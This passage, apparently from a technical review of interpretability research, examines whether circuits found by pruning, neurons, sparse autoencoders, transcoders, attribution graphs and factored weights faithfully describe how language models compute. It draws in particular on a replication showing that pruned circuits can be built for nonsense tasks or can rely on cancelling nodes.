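The networks were not trained after masking, but the masks carried information from the earlier training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is itself training. Many of the weights their masks delete were already moving towards zero, so deleting them moves the network in the direction training would have taken it.

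A mask can also be learned from scratch. Zhou and colleagues gave each weight a probability of being active and tuned the probabilities by gradient descent, which raised accuracy on the photographs to 65.4%. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random sampling was holding this method back. They gave each weight a score instead, and used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer. The score of the weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ changes at each step according to

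$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v} \, Z_u w_{uv}$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the input of $v$, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The product $Z_u w_{uv}$ is what the connection adds to the input of $v$, or would add if it were switched on. If this addition would lower the loss, the score rises, and a connection outside the subnetwork can get back in. Gao and colleagues prune with a close relative of this method. Both methods use a hard cut-off and a surrogate gradient.

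Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a large random network without changing any weights, even in the first and last layers. It matched a trained ResNet-34 at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and used fewer weights. Similar subnetworks have been found in language models. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied several masks to a single random weight matrix, so that each masked copy served as a different layer. With word embeddings taken from a trained model, the masked network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another.

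### Why random parts are enough

Ramanujan and colleagues explain their result with a counting argument. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to work as well as a trained network, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them works is roughly

$$(1 - q)^S$$

If $q$, the chance that a given subnetwork succeeds, is one in a trillion and there are ten trillion subnetworks, the chance that none succeeds is about 0.00005. Real networks have far more subnetworks, since a layer with 1,000 weights has about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The argument is only rough, because subnetworks that share most of their weights do not succeed or fail independently.

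*Slot Machines* (2021) uses the name "strong lottery ticket conjecture" for the idea that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of parameters. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) notes that later theoretical work supports the idea that masking a random network can be as effective as training it.

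The proofs draw on the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, with the random numbers 0.88, 0.62, 0.21, −0.13 and −0.45 and a target of 0.30, keeping 0.88, −0.13 and −0.45 matches the target exactly. Five numbers have 32 subsets and 20 numbers have over a million, so the gaps between possible sums shrink quickly as the list grows. A few dozen random numbers are usually enough to come very close to any moderate target.

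In a network, the numbers are the contributions of parallel routes from one neuron to another. Suppose a trained network has a weight of 0.30 between two neurons. A random network can have many routes between them, each through a different neuron in between, and a mask can keep only the routes whose contributions add up to 0.30. Doing this for every weight imitates the whole trained network without changing any of the random values.

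The same arithmetic applies when researchers prune a trained model. Many nodes raise or lower the logits, and the pruning search can keep those whose contributions add up to answers that score well on the task.

These results do not show that small circuits are usually artifacts of the search. ResNet-34 has over 20 million weights, and the random subnetwork that matched it was not much use as an explanation. Gao and colleagues' string circuit has only 12 nodes, so a search has far fewer ways to build one that merely matches the model's behaviour. But a matching circuit is also much easier to build from a trained model than from random weights, because the trained model already contains detectors for things such as names and quotation marks.

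Frankle and Carbin's better-known lottery ticket hypothesis instead holds that a random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well when trained on their own. To find one, researchers train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and train again. Zhou and colleagues report that networks stripped of 95% to 99.5% of their weights in this way performed as well as the originals. Researchers train these subnetworks after applying the mask, so their success is much weaker evidence of what a mask can create by itself.

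### Repeating the experiment on simple English

Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites the random-network results as a reason to distrust pruned circuits. A reader of the post replied that anyone who sorts through enough oddly shaped scraps of metal will eventually find one that works as a screw. This doesn't prove, the reader argued, that a screw's shape is no evidence of its purpose. The reader had confused the two lottery ticket claims and conceded this when Drori pointed it out, but the objection still has some force. Showing that a search can build a circuit from unrelated parts does not show that a particular circuit came about that way. To establish that, researchers have to compare the circuit with the model it came from.

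Drori made this comparison in 2026 in the Anthropic Fellows Program, the AI company's research scheme, with Nick Turner and Jeff Wu as mentors. The experiments used four two-layer transformers, each trained on 2 billion tokens of simple English stories. One was dense, and the other three each had only 1 in 64, 1 in 200 or 1 in 500 weights nonzero. The models had between 0.5 million and 1.4 million nonzero weights, so comparisons between them are rough.

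There were three tasks:

- Continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same kind of sentence about a girl with "she". The prompts used five male and five female names.
- Continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name.
- End a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

Sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. The exception was the punctuation task, where only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

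The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the second task, an attention head attends most to the early part of the sentence. It carries a negative value for a male name and a positive one for a female name, and a positive total makes "him" less likely. If the head gave, to use made-up numbers, 0.3 of its attention to the first name and 0.1 to the second, Leo followed by Mia would give −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the circuit would favour "him". With the names swapped, the total would be +0.2 and it would favour "her". This is a sensible way to do the task, but the activations behind this account come from the pruned network, and Drori found that pruned networks can work quite differently from the models they come from.

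### A circuit for a nonsense task

In one test, Drori changed the correct answers in the first task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, so "when rita went to the woods," had to be followed by another "when". The search still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the nonsense word a probability above 95%. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

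Part of this circuit may well reflect the model's own computation, because the model does distinguish male names from female ones. The search added a connection from that distinction to two arbitrary words. It also had to remove the model's usual predictions, because the loss in this test is computed over every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she".

Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was three times as large, but worrying that it exists at all. Its size provides a useful control. If a real task in this model needed 30 nodes, its circuit would be no smaller than one the search can build for an arbitrary rule. A 10-node circuit passes this control, but the model may still work differently. Many parts of the model probably push towards "he" or "she" already, so an artificial circuit would be easier to build for the real task than for the nonsense task.

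### Nodes that change their meaning

The other tests examine the circuits' internals. In the pronoun circuit, the attention head attends equally to every token instead of picking out the name. It still passes on the name's gender, because the value nodes respond to little else, but the signal is weaker. With equal attention over eight tokens, the name accounts for only an eighth of the head's output, so a later part of the network may have to amplify the signal.

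Drori also found nodes that respond to different things before and after pruning. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in a circuit for the second task. The change is fairly mild, because male names give a higher value than female names in both cases.

Another node in that task changes more seriously. In the pruned network, its value at the last token shows the gender of the first name, and it lowers the logit for "him" when that name is female. In the full model, that value does not depend on the first name, so the node can't lower the logit on that basis. Similarly, one node in the punctuation task is negative on questions and close to zero on other sentences, but only in the pruned network, so it would be wrong to call it a question detector in the full model.

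Pruning can change what a node responds to without changing its weights, because it changes the node's inputs. Suppose one earlier node sends it +1 on questions and another sends it −1 on questions. In the full model, the two signals cancel and the node ignores questions. If pruning removes the second signal, the node starts responding to questions.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

For the second task, Drori ran the search only on prompts with one male and one female name. On all of these prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the right answer, and so does choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him".

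The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where Alex is a male name in the training stories, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". Counting only "him" and "her", the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they matched. The model therefore can't rely mainly on the second rule.

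Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the prompts. In 77 runs, the circuit met the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule. Someone who checked only the loss would have counted all 77 as successes.

If the search had included same-gender prompts, a circuit that used the second rule would have missed its target. But researchers can add such prompts only if they have already thought of the rival rule. The second rule may also have a minor influence in the full model, which could partly explain why the model's average probability falls from 0.89 to 0.81. A circuit that isolates this influence would capture a real part of the model's computation but still be a bad explanation of how the model does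 the task.

Drori acknowledges that the 100 runs may be less independent than they seem. They all used the same search settings, which Drori had tuned beforehand, and other settings might have favoured the first rule more often.

### How removing parts can create an ability

Parts of a network often have opposite effects on the output, so a search that removes parts can remove ones that cancel out and leave the output almost unchanged. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in the full model. A small circuit contributes +3, and two other nodes contribute +5 and −5.

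| Nodes ablated | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Both other nodes | 3 |
| Only the +5 node | −2 |
| Only the −5 node | 8 |
| Only the small circuit | 0 |

Each of the two extra nodes affects the answer more than the whole circuit does. But a search for the smallest circuit will drop both, because removing them together doesn't change the lead. The remaining circuit passes the usual tests. It reproduces the lead exactly, and ablating it from the full model leaves a lead of 0.

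If the two nodes cancelled exactly on every possible input, omitting them would not affect any prediction about the output. But the search can only check the prompts it has. On a different kind of prompt, the second node might contribute −1 instead of −5. The full model's lead would then be 7, while the circuit's would still be 3.

Cancellation can also produce a behaviour that the model does not have. Here are three invented nodes that affect the choice between "when" and "is" in the nonsense task. Positive numbers favour "when", the right answer after a female name.

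| Nodes | After a female name | After a male name |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 |
| B | +1 | −5 |
| C | −3 | +3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | +3 | −3 |

With all three nodes active, the model gives the two words equal logits. Without C, the nonsense answer leads by 3 logits for either gender. If these were the only two words, the cross-entropy would be 0.049, below the 0.05 that Drori's circuit achieved. Mean ablation would not prevent this. If male and female names are equally common in the prompts used for averaging, C's mean is 0, so replacing C with its mean is the same as deleting it.

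Another reader of Drori's post described the same problem in parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components. The reader said that in a very large graph, a search can find a very small set of nodes that produces almost any result once the others are ablated, because it can pick nodes whose effects cancel as needed. The reader recommends removing varied subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen at random or to cause as much damage as possible. In the first example above, removing the +5 node without its partner would expose the problem.

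### Help from layer normalisation

A pruned circuit can also gain strength from layer normalisation, the rescaling that can contribute to self-repair. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole stream has a size of 10. Together they write 1.0, and dividing by 10 gives a signal of 0.1. If pruning leaves only one of these nodes and shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the remaining node's 0.1 is divided by 1, so the signal is still 0.1.

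$$\frac{10 \times 0.1}{10} = \frac{0.1}{1} = 0.1$$

The one-node circuit gives the same output as the ten-node circuit, so the search will select the smaller one. A reader would then conclude that a single node performs the computation, when the model uses ten.

Drori found signs of this effect. After the last layer, the residual stream was smaller in the pruned network than in the original, so the final normalisation amplified it more. To test how much this mattered, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers by which it divided the stream, and used them in the pruned network. With this change, the remaining node in the example would give a signal of only 0.1 / 10 = 0.01, and the circuit would need the other nine nodes to restore it.

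Freezing the normalisation in this way made circuits much larger at the same loss, so much of their small size had come from amplification. It did not reliably make them more faithful. On same-gender prompts in the second task, it improved circuits from the model with 3,072 residual channels but worsened those from the model with 1,024, which surprised Drori. The difference might come from luck in the search settings, since Drori tuned these once for each model and task.

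Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle, because it stops the pruned network from amplifying a weak signal. But the saved numbers come from the full model and can vary between prompts, so they could give the circuit information that its own nodes do not carry.

Gao and colleagues' models use a simpler form of layer normalisation that also rescales the stream, so their circuits could benefit in the same way. Rescaling the final logits after pruning provides a second source of amplification. However, their mean ablation probably shrinks the stream less than zero ablation does.

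### Is the pruning or the model at fault?

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether training with few weights is a good idea. A sparse model could have simple mechanisms that this search fails to find. Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search so that its circuits do well on that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until someone does this, the size advantage that Gao and colleagues report applies to circuits that do the task, and may not carry over to circuits that describe the model.

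The failures also may not apply in full to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set ablated nodes to zero. Drori chose this method early on because it produced smaller circuits in most comparisons, but later had doubts about it. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes instead of 10. The replication does not show how small a nonsense circuit could be under mean ablation. One reader of the post had generally found that zero ablation gave larger circuits, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

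Gao and colleagues support their circuits by showing that deleting one badly damages the model. But a circuit can pass that test while omitting large contributions that cancel each other out. They also predict the intact model's errors, and that evidence does not have this weakness.

The same researchers also tested whether an explanation can treat a circuit's nodes as yes-or-no signals, in which case the exact strength of each signal should not matter. They replaced each node's activations with just two possible values and checked whether the circuit could still do its task. Often it could, but the results were very noisy. They find this encouraging but say that their method does not perform well on this part of causal scrubbing.

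A simple measure that separates faithful circuits from unfaithful ones is hard to find. Drori ablated each node in the full model, picked the 20 or so whose removal raised the task loss most, and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori checked scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all inputs and had no obvious meaning. They may act like constants that keep later activations in their normal range, in which case leaving them out would not make the explanation of the task wrong. Drori was therefore not convinced that this was the right measure.

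### Reading weights without pruning

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by ablating one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the network running. With only one weight removed, there are no other removals whose effects could cancel its own, and the later parts of the network receive nearly normal inputs. Researchers can also do this on ordinary text, with no task for a search to exploit.

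*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is another version of the work described earlier, in which a language model writes a rule for when each weight matters. The rules held up on new text for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformers, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. The rates given earlier are lower because they come from a stricter test, which also widens the gap between sparse and dense models.

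In Drori's own sparse model, one of those in this work, the researchers examined the 20 most influential input weights of a neuron that responds to verbs of speaking, such as "said" and "whispered". Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speaking, and three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed". Others respond mainly to commas and full stops. Not every weight passed the test individually, but the results as a whole support Drori's view that the trained model has readable structure even where pruning gives a misleading account of it.

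A weight can also seem unreadable because the rules used to describe it are too simple. One weight from the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string while it is still inside one. A quotation mark can open or close a string, and the token alone does not show which. Rules that could look only at the current token failed, scoring −0.98 on a scale where a perfect rule scores 1. When the rules could refer to the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.75.

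Studying weights individually has weaknesses that studying circuits does not. If a weight has a backup, ablating it alone may have almost no effect, so researchers would learn little about it. And a list of individual weights, each with a rule for when it matters, does not explain how the weights combine to carry out a task.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Drori's conflicting rules are not an isolated case, since several different circuits also replicated one model's behaviour in the work mentioned earlier. If a model has two working copies of a mechanism, two different circuits can each describe something real, though neither is complete. The problem is more serious when the circuits imply different algorithms and researchers do not know which one, if either, the intact model runs.

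New prompts can sometimes settle the matter, as same-gender names did. But two different algorithms can agree on every possible input. In a discussion of whether transcoders are faithful, Lange gives the example of two models that have both learned to multiply perfectly. One could add a number to itself repeatedly and the other could use the method taught in schools, and no test of their answers would distinguish them.

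The two ways of multiplying differ in their intermediate results. For 12 × 13, repeated addition of 12 produces 84 on the way to 156, while the school method adds 36 and 120 and never produces 84. Researchers who want to know which method a model uses would have to look for these intermediate results inside the intact model, change them, and see whether the answer changes as it would under the proposed method.

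## Circuits in ordinary networks: neurons, learned features and factored weights

Most language models are dense, so researchers who want to find a small circuit in one must first choose what each node represents. This choice can greatly change the number of nodes. Suppose a model records whether a noun is singular or plural as a pattern across 1,000 channels. A circuit needs 1,000 nodes to carry this information if each node is a channel, but only one if each node is a pattern.

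Some units, such as neurons, already exist in the model. Others come from an extra network or a set of factors that researchers fit to the model. Researchers may then test the circuit on this fitted approximation instead of the original model, and a good score would show only that the circuit is faithful to the approximation.

### Neurons

Researchers can define an MLP layer's neurons as either the activations just after the nonlinear function or the entries of the layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the output, which made neurons look like a poor choice of unit for circuits. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts separately on each activation, but not on each entry of the output, which encourages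 useful quantities to line up with single activations.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, then used mean ablation to test the circuits on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes.

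To rank the neurons, they used a method called RelP. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes in their experiments, but RelP needs one, because it first simplifies the network. For each input, it holds fixed the attention patterns, the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream, and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. A neuron's score is then

$$\left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

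where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two sentences, $m$ is the gap between the logits of the two verb forms, and the slope comes from the simplified network. One correction is necessary. Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal $x$, their product is $x^2$ and its slope is $2x$, so slope times input gives $2x^2$, twice the right amount. RelP therefore halves the slope at each such multiplication.

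With this ranking, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers used the simplified network only to rank neurons and ran the ablations on Llama itself. A poor approximation could make them choose the wrong neurons, but it could not inflate the circuit's score.

The circuit covers less of the model's computation than its 200 neurons might suggest. It includes only MLP neurons, and the attention layers keep running. The score also compares only two forms of one verb, so it tests whether the neurons account for the choice between singular and plural, not whether they account for the prediction that a verb comes next.

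Counting a circuit's connections gives a much larger number than counting its neurons. Arora and colleagues scored the edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. By comparison, the string-closing circuit in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model has 9 edges. A circuit in a dense model can therefore have few neurons but far too many connections for anyone to follow.

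A small set of neurons can also be hard to interpret. For example, one important neuron in the agreement circuit responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In another experiment, they asked a chat-tuned version of the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.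 A single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

These interventions took place in the intact model, so they are good evidence that the groups influence the answer. But the researchers chose a separate strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation, and some of these values may never occur naturally. The experiment also does not show what the other 234 neurons do.

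### Circuits for a single prompt

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with the aim of making its neurons easier to interpret. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but at each position only the 8 most active pass anything on. Unlike Gao and colleagues' models, it has dense weights.

In a test of whether the neurons were readable, a language model described 100 of them and then used each description to predict where that neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text about equally well and 50% for guessing.

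They then looked for circuits that reproduce a single prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The search ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them until the circuit alone gave "eat" at least 95% of the full model's probability. All other MLP neurons were set to zero. This is less disruptive than in most models because nearly all of this model's MLP neurons are already at zero on any given token. Eleven neurons were enough. On 14 of 15 further prompts, the search reached the same target with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

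The researchers also zeroed each circuit in the full model and measured what share of the word's original probability remained. This share varied widely, as these five prompts show.

| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Share of probability from circuit alone | Share left without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
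| door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

The three neurons for "mirror" can produce the word, yet the model seems to predict it almost as well without them. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways. The score may explain part of the result, because probabilities change very little near 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a word's probability and the combined probability of all other words, do not have this problem. For "mirror", they are about 6.9 in the full model, 3.2 in the circuit alone and 2.2 in the model without the circuit. The circuit alone gives less than half of the full model's log-odds, and removing it lowers them by about two thirds. Scores based on probability therefore make this circuit look more faithful and less necessary than it is.

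A circuit fitted to one prompt shows which neurons are enough to produce one word in one context, but it does not establish a rule. The search and the test use the same prompt, so the neurons may produce the right word by coincidence. Korznikov and colleagues interpret the "eat" circuit as a small program that predicts a verb about eating when a hungry character goes looking for something to do. Testing that interpretation would require running the same 11 neurons on other sentences about hunger, and on sentences that are worded the same except that the character is bored or lost.

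There is some evidence besides the score. The researchers interpreted the neurons from their activity on other text, so the labels do not depend on this prompt. When they set the neuron for hunger to −5 times its activation, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. This is a drastic intervention, though, because the neuron can't normally take a negative value.

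### Learned features

Researchers often prefer learned features to neurons because a dense network may spread one concept over many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues measured this by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers of 8,192 neurons. A sparse neuron typically corresponded to about 20 dense ones, and a dense neuron typically mixed about 150 sparse ones. A mechanism with one node in the sparse layer could therefore need 20 in the dense layer, even though the two layers compute nearly the same function.

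A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It takes a vector of activations $x$, converts it into a much longer list of feature values $f$, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the original vector from those that remain:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ are learned. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature stands for. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore imitates the layer's calculation, while an SAE only re-describes a result that the model has already computed.

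Neither does this perfectly. The difference between the true vector and the rebuilt one is the error term:

$$\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

A small error term doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues could check this in their sparse model, because the true parts of each MLP output are known. At each position the output is a sum of at most eight vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and eight active at a time. An SAE could in principle have found the true vectors exactly.

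The SAE's normalised squared error was only 0.038, but its features matched the true vectors poorly. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers compared each true vector with the most similar feature direction in the SAE and found an average similarity of 0.465. The transcoder had an error of 0.01 and an average similarity of 0.709, which still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. It also matched the true vectors better than the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active features and the rule for selecting them. They suggest that an SAE can rebuild a vector from convenient features that the layer never used, and that a transcoder has less room to do this because it must predict the layer's output from its input.

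The result covers only one layer of a small model, so it does not rule out the failure mentioned earlier, in which transcoders spanning several layers turned a chain of steps into a sum of single steps.

#### What error terms do to the score

Researchers who test a circuit of learned features have to decide whether to keep or ablate the error terms. If they keep them, the network still receives everything that the features missed. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in the full model, with the features accounting for 2.1 of this and the error terms for 0.9. With the error terms in place, a circuit containing all the features has a lead of 3 and a faithfulness score of 1. With the error terms ablated, its lead is 2.1 and its score is 0.7. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the error terms, which nobody has interpreted.

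A compromise is to treat each error term as a node and include it in the circuit only if its attribution score is high enough. Arora and colleagues followed this usual practice when they compared neurons with SAE features. But an error term is a whole vector, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, while a neuron's activation is one number, so counting each as one node favours the SAE. The finding that neurons gave equally small circuits is therefore stronger than it looks, since neurons leave no error.

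In further tests on two Gemma 2 models, MLP neurons came close to the SAEs or matched them, and wider SAEs made little difference to circuit size. All these tests used the same subject-verb agreement task, so neurons may not do as well on other tasks.

#### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic build a graph of features for one prompt at a time in *Circuit tracing* (2025). The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the MLP layers with these features, keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt, and add an error term at every layer and position. The influence of one feature on another is then linear, so they can calculate it directly and draw it as an edge. Finally,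 they prune the graph to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output.

The error terms make the unpruned stand-in reproduce the model's output exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the features, because it would hold even if they were useless and the error terms produced the whole output. Anthropic's researchers therefore use two scores that penalize the graph for relying on error terms. The completeness score is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features and input tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. Both scores are best at 1, so this "completeness" is scaled in the opposite direction from the removal score, where 0 is perfect.

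The replacement score is the stricter of the two. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error terms, the completeness score is 0.8. But if every path from the tokens to the output has two steps, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence on the output comes from the tokens rather than from error terms. With four steps, 41% does. A graph may therefore explain most of the input to each node and still leave most of a long chain of reasoning unexplained.

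Both scores measure how much of the stand-in consists of features, not whether the model would respond to a change as the graph predicts. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. To check a graph against the model, the researchers change features in the model itself and see whether later features and the output respond as expected.

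The neuron experiment with Dallas adds some independent support. Arora and colleagues' six groups of neurons match the groups that Anthropic's researchers found when they used learned features to trace the same question in a different model. However, Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they selected their 23 neurons.

### Factored weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make new units out of the weights. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, in which many entries are zero. For an input vector $h$, the layer then computes

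$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i z_i B_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad z_i = hA_i$$

Here $A_i$ is a column of $A$ and $B_i$ is a row of $B$. Unit $i$ reads the inputs for which $A_i$ has a nonzero entry, combines them into a single number $z_i$, and writes to the outputs for which $B_i$ has a nonzero entry. For example, a unit that reads two inputs with weights 1 and 2 and writes to two outputs with weights 3 and 1 has four edges, and it has the same effect as four ordinary weights of 3, 1, 6 and 2.

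The method has four steps:

1. Set a limit on the number of nonzero entries in $A$ and $B$ together. In the main experiment on GPT-2 small, this was half the number of entries in $W$.
2. Collect inputs to the layer from ordinary text, and look for the $A$ and $B$ that bring $hAB$ closest to $hW$ on these inputs. Finding the best pair is infeasible, so the algorithm improves one matrix while holding the other fixed, then swaps, and keeps to the limit throughout.
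3. Rank the units by an estimate of their effect on a task.
4. Keep the highest-ranked units and fix the others at their average, then do the reverse to see how much the task suffers.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix, the output matrix of the MLP in one layer of GPT-2 small. Their replacement needed only a few thousand tokens of text to bring the model's loss close to its original value, while the alternatives needed about a million. They compared circuits only between replacements whose losses were within 0.001 of each other. On four tasks, including name completion, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from transcoders or from a method that splits weights into learned components. They had to modify the weight-splitting method because the original version never came close enough to the model's loss. They found the same advantage under zero ablation, and in single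 matrices of other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Some of the saving comes from how the researchers count edges. A version of the experiment covering all 12 layers has about 767 units per matrix. The matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit that reads and writes everything has 3,840 edges. If half of the matrix's 2.36 million entries were shared among 767 units, each would have about 1,500. Counting edges therefore puts any method with dense units at a disadvantage, even if it needs somewhat fewer units. The researchers tested two exact factorisations of the matrix with dense units, and both needed more edges. This supports their claim that the sparse connections produce the saving, but 1,500 edges per unit is still far too many for a person to read.

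The sufficiency score is the circuit's result divided by that of the unpruned replacement. Like Wang and colleagues' formula, it subtracts no baseline, so an empty circuit could score well, especially in the single-matrix tests, where the other 47 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small keep working normally. The necessity test is more informative here because it measures how much performance on the task drops when the chosen units are removed.

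A circuit's score also depends on which model it is compared with. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits in the original model, by 3 in the unpruned replacement and by 2.7 in the circuit. Yan and colleagues' score would be 0.9 because it compares the circuit with the replacement, but the circuit has only 68% of the original model's lead. Matching the two models' losses on ordinary text makes a large gap less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement does each task in the same way or equally well.

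#### Replacing every matrix

The replacement matches the model less closely when it covers the whole network. Yan and colleagues factored all 48 matrices in GPT-2 small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero entries, about a third of the original number. Small errors in each layer accumulated, and the factored model's loss was 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries on more text, without adding new ones, and the loss fell to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on more than 100 times as much text.

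This extra training improves the replacement as a language model, but it teaches the replacement to predict the next word in the text rather than to match GPT-2's output. The replacement may therefore solve some tasks in ways that GPT-2 does not. Circuits in the fine-tuned version worked on all four tasks by the researchers' tests, but these findings are about the fine-tuned version and not necessarily about GPT-2.

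The comparison with a model trained from scratch was about even on two tasks. On name completion and documentation strings, ablating that model's circuits did little harm or even helped. But about a third of the model's weights were nonzero, compared with about 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so these results are weak evidence about those models.

In another experiment, the researchers fitted $A$ and $B$ directly to the weights, without using any text. With a limit of a quarter of the original entries, the product was closer to $W$ than when they fitted it to the layer's inputs (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415). But under tight limits such as this one, it predicted text less well because it used some of its entries for inputs that rarely occur.

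Yan and colleagues also tested one unit in the original GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they used the unit's list of inputs to edit the original weight matrix. The edit raised the logit for "down" relative to that for "left" by 0.216, with almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. This test concerns the original model, but only half of the edit came from the factorisation. The researchers derived the other half, the direction in which the edit writes, from the two answer words. An edit based directly on the layer's activation for the prompt did even better.

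The researchers acknowledge that the units are not unique; a different limit, starting point or sample of text could give different ones. When they examined six highly ranked units from the greater-than task, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. This is encouraging, but six units is a very small sample.

### Bridges and fitted surrogates

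Gao and colleagues' bridges connect two complete models, one dense and one weight-sparse. At each layer, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The researchers train the sparse model and the maps together so that a run can start in one model, switch to the other partway through, and still end with a similar prediction. They can then change a node they understand in the sparse model, translate the change, and apply it to the dense model. In preliminary experiments, such changes shifted the dense model's output in the intended direction.

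A successful edit shows that the translated change has a meaningful effect on the dense model, but not that the dense model has the sparse model's circuit. Suppose both models represent the type of quotation mark, but the sparse model looks it up with one attention head and the dense model combines the outputs of twenty. A bridge could translate this representation correctly in both directions even though the two models compute it differently.

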